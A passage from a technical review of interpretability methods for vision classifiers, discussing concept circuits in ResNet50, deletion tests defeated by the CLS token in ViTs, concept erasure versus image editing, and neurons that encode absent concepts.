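Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), keep individual neurons as the basic units but link them across layers. They start from the neurons that respond to an image more strongly than to 99% of other images. To link one of these to a neuron in the next layer, they set the first neuron's activation to zero and measure how much the second's falls. They also require the two neurons to share enough of their most activating images, because a strong connection alone may link unrelated concepts. For a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

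To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed the circuits' neurons and measured the average class score before the softmax on 100 ImageNet images. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random, or only from outside the circuits.

| Neurons removed | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
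| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits does much more damage, but this is partly because the method starts from unusually active neurons. Setting an active neuron to zero is a bigger change than zeroing one that was already close to zero. Removing equally active neurons outside the circuits would be a fairer control. The drop in class score also doesn't show that each circuit represents one concept.

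One example comes closer to testing whether the circuits represent what their images suggest. ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Setting the soccer-ball circuit to zero raised the score for the correct class, and so did doubling the activations in the black-dog circuit. Both results fit that interpretation, but they come from only one photograph.

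These results are compatible with the finding that neurons performed poorly in Kim and colleagues' circuits. There is a reason to expect CNN channels to line up with concepts, and it does not apply to residual channels.

### A deletion test that the CLS token defeats

Akash and colleagues reported a deletion score of 0.90 for ResNet34 when they used CLIP-based maps to tie each direction to a named concept. Without these maps, removing the top concepts gave a score of only 0.51.

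The next experiment applied the method to ViT-B/16. It rebuilt the patch tokens before the last block from 25 named concepts per class, then ran that block and the classifier on the rebuilt tokens. On 500 ImageNet classes, the resulting predictions matched the originals 98% of the time, but the deletion score was only 0.02.

Akash and colleagues left the CLS token unchanged, and by the last block that token already contains most of what the classifier needs. Removing a concept from the patch tokens therefore can't have much effect, so they warn against concluding that the transformer doesn't use these concepts. CE-FAM's contribution score would fail on the final patch tokens for a similar reason.

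Because of the same problem, the 98% agreement is little evidence that the 25 concepts describe the patch tokens. If the prediction hardly depends on the tokens at this stage, a poor reconstruction of them will preserve it just as well as a good one.

There is also reason to expect a poor reconstruction, because the method allows only non-negative weights and directions, so the tokens it rebuilds can't contain negative values. This suits a CNN layer that ends in a ReLU, but a transformer's residual channels can be negative. Akash and colleagues report running the method on the transformer without modification.

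This could help explain why the maps were so poor. In the examples, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. Being cold-blooded has no location in an image, so no map of it could be right. Maps of colours and textures, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, were better. Akash and colleagues take the maps as a sign that their kind of decomposition doesn't transfer readily to transformers. That is a fair reading for this method, but the maps are weaker evidence about fusion with signed weights.

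The deletion test is more informative for networks without a CLS token. On photographs of skin lesions, the method's maps for a CNN mostly followed the edge of the lesion, and they were tidy and consistent enough to give no reason to suspect that the concepts had missed anything important. But the deletion score was 0.42, compared with 0.95 for retinal photographs. Akash and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on texture inside the lesion, which the named concepts had largely missed.

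For a vision transformer, a better test would act in a middle layer, before the CLS token has collected most of its information. If v is the concept vector for "fish", with length one, and R is the region that the map marks, one would replace

$$z(p)\;\to\; z(p) - \bigl(v\cdot z(p)\bigr)\,v \qquad\text{for } p\in R.$$

If the classifier relies on the fish where the map shows it, this edit should lower the score for "tench" more than two controls do. The first control makes the same edit at equally many patches outside R, to test whether the location matters. The second makes an equally large change along a random direction inside R, to test whether the concept matters. Later layers may partly compensate for the edit, so a small effect would be weaker evidence than a large one.

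### Concepts that remain after their pixels are gone

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, compared removing a concept from a model's activations with removing it from the picture. They studied zero-shot CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, using concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder. For each image, they looked for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal from the image embedding changed the prediction. For one group of ship images, "sea" and "freight" formed such a set.

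They then used an image generator to remove the same concepts from the photographs, for example by replacing the sea with a white background or grass. The prediction stayed the same for 96% of the edited images across several classes. The embeddings also still had a positive similarity to the removed concepts.

Canizales and colleagues conclude that the encoders may infer concepts from context, such as the sea from a ship. The vector for "sea" may also point partly towards "ship", because the two words often go together. A ship on a white background would then score above zero for "sea" even if the encoder inferred nothing about water. Removing the "ship" direction from the "sea" vector and measuring the similarity again would help to distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a concept map for "sea" could highlight the hull of a ship.

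The experiment also shows that erasing a concept from an embedding can do more than its name suggests. One of the erasure methods sets the score of concept c to zero, keeps the scores of all other listed concepts fixed, and otherwise changes the embedding z as little as possible. Let c⊥ be the part of c at right angles to all the other concept vectors. The change then has length

$$\frac{|c\cdot z|}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert}.$$

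With 150 to 300 concepts on the list, c⊥ can be short. If the score is 0.2 and c⊥ has length 0.1, the change has length 2, twice the length of a normalised embedding. The prediction may then flip simply because the new embedding doesn't resemble that of any real image. This might explain why erasing "tennis" alone changed ResNet18's prediction for nearly every satellite photograph classified as annual crops.

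Erasing a direction therefore tests whether the rest of the network is sensitive to that direction, while editing the photograph tests whether the prediction depends on the visible thing. For these ships, the network was sensitive to the "sea" direction, but the prediction did not depend on the visible sea.

### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

A model can also use the absence of a concept as evidence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from something else. Their example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly from its snout and feet and partly from the absence of other breeds' snouts.

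Suppose a "goldfish" unit adds the response to orange scales and subtracts the response to a clownfish's white stripes. It is active for a goldfish and inactive for a clownfish. The absence of stripes helps identify the goldfish, but it has no position in the photograph, so no heat map of that photograph can show it.

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the map for "goldfish" on photographs of other classes, where the clownfish's stripes would have a negative value. For a single neuron, they also look for the images that lower its activation most. They tested both ideas on a small network they had built by hand to distinguish rightward motion from motion in both directions, so they knew the right explanation. The modified methods showed that leftward motion suppresses the output, which the usual methods missed. They also report that ImageNet classifiers use absent concepts and that accounting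 for them improves debiasing.

Fused maps can represent this kind of suppression through negative weights, but Grad-CAM and CE-FAM then set negative sums to zero. In a map of the clownfish, the stripes could therefore look the same as empty water. Deletion tests can also miss suppression, because removing "stripes" from a photograph of a goldfish changes nothing. A researcher has to add stripes to find out whether the classifier relies on their absence.
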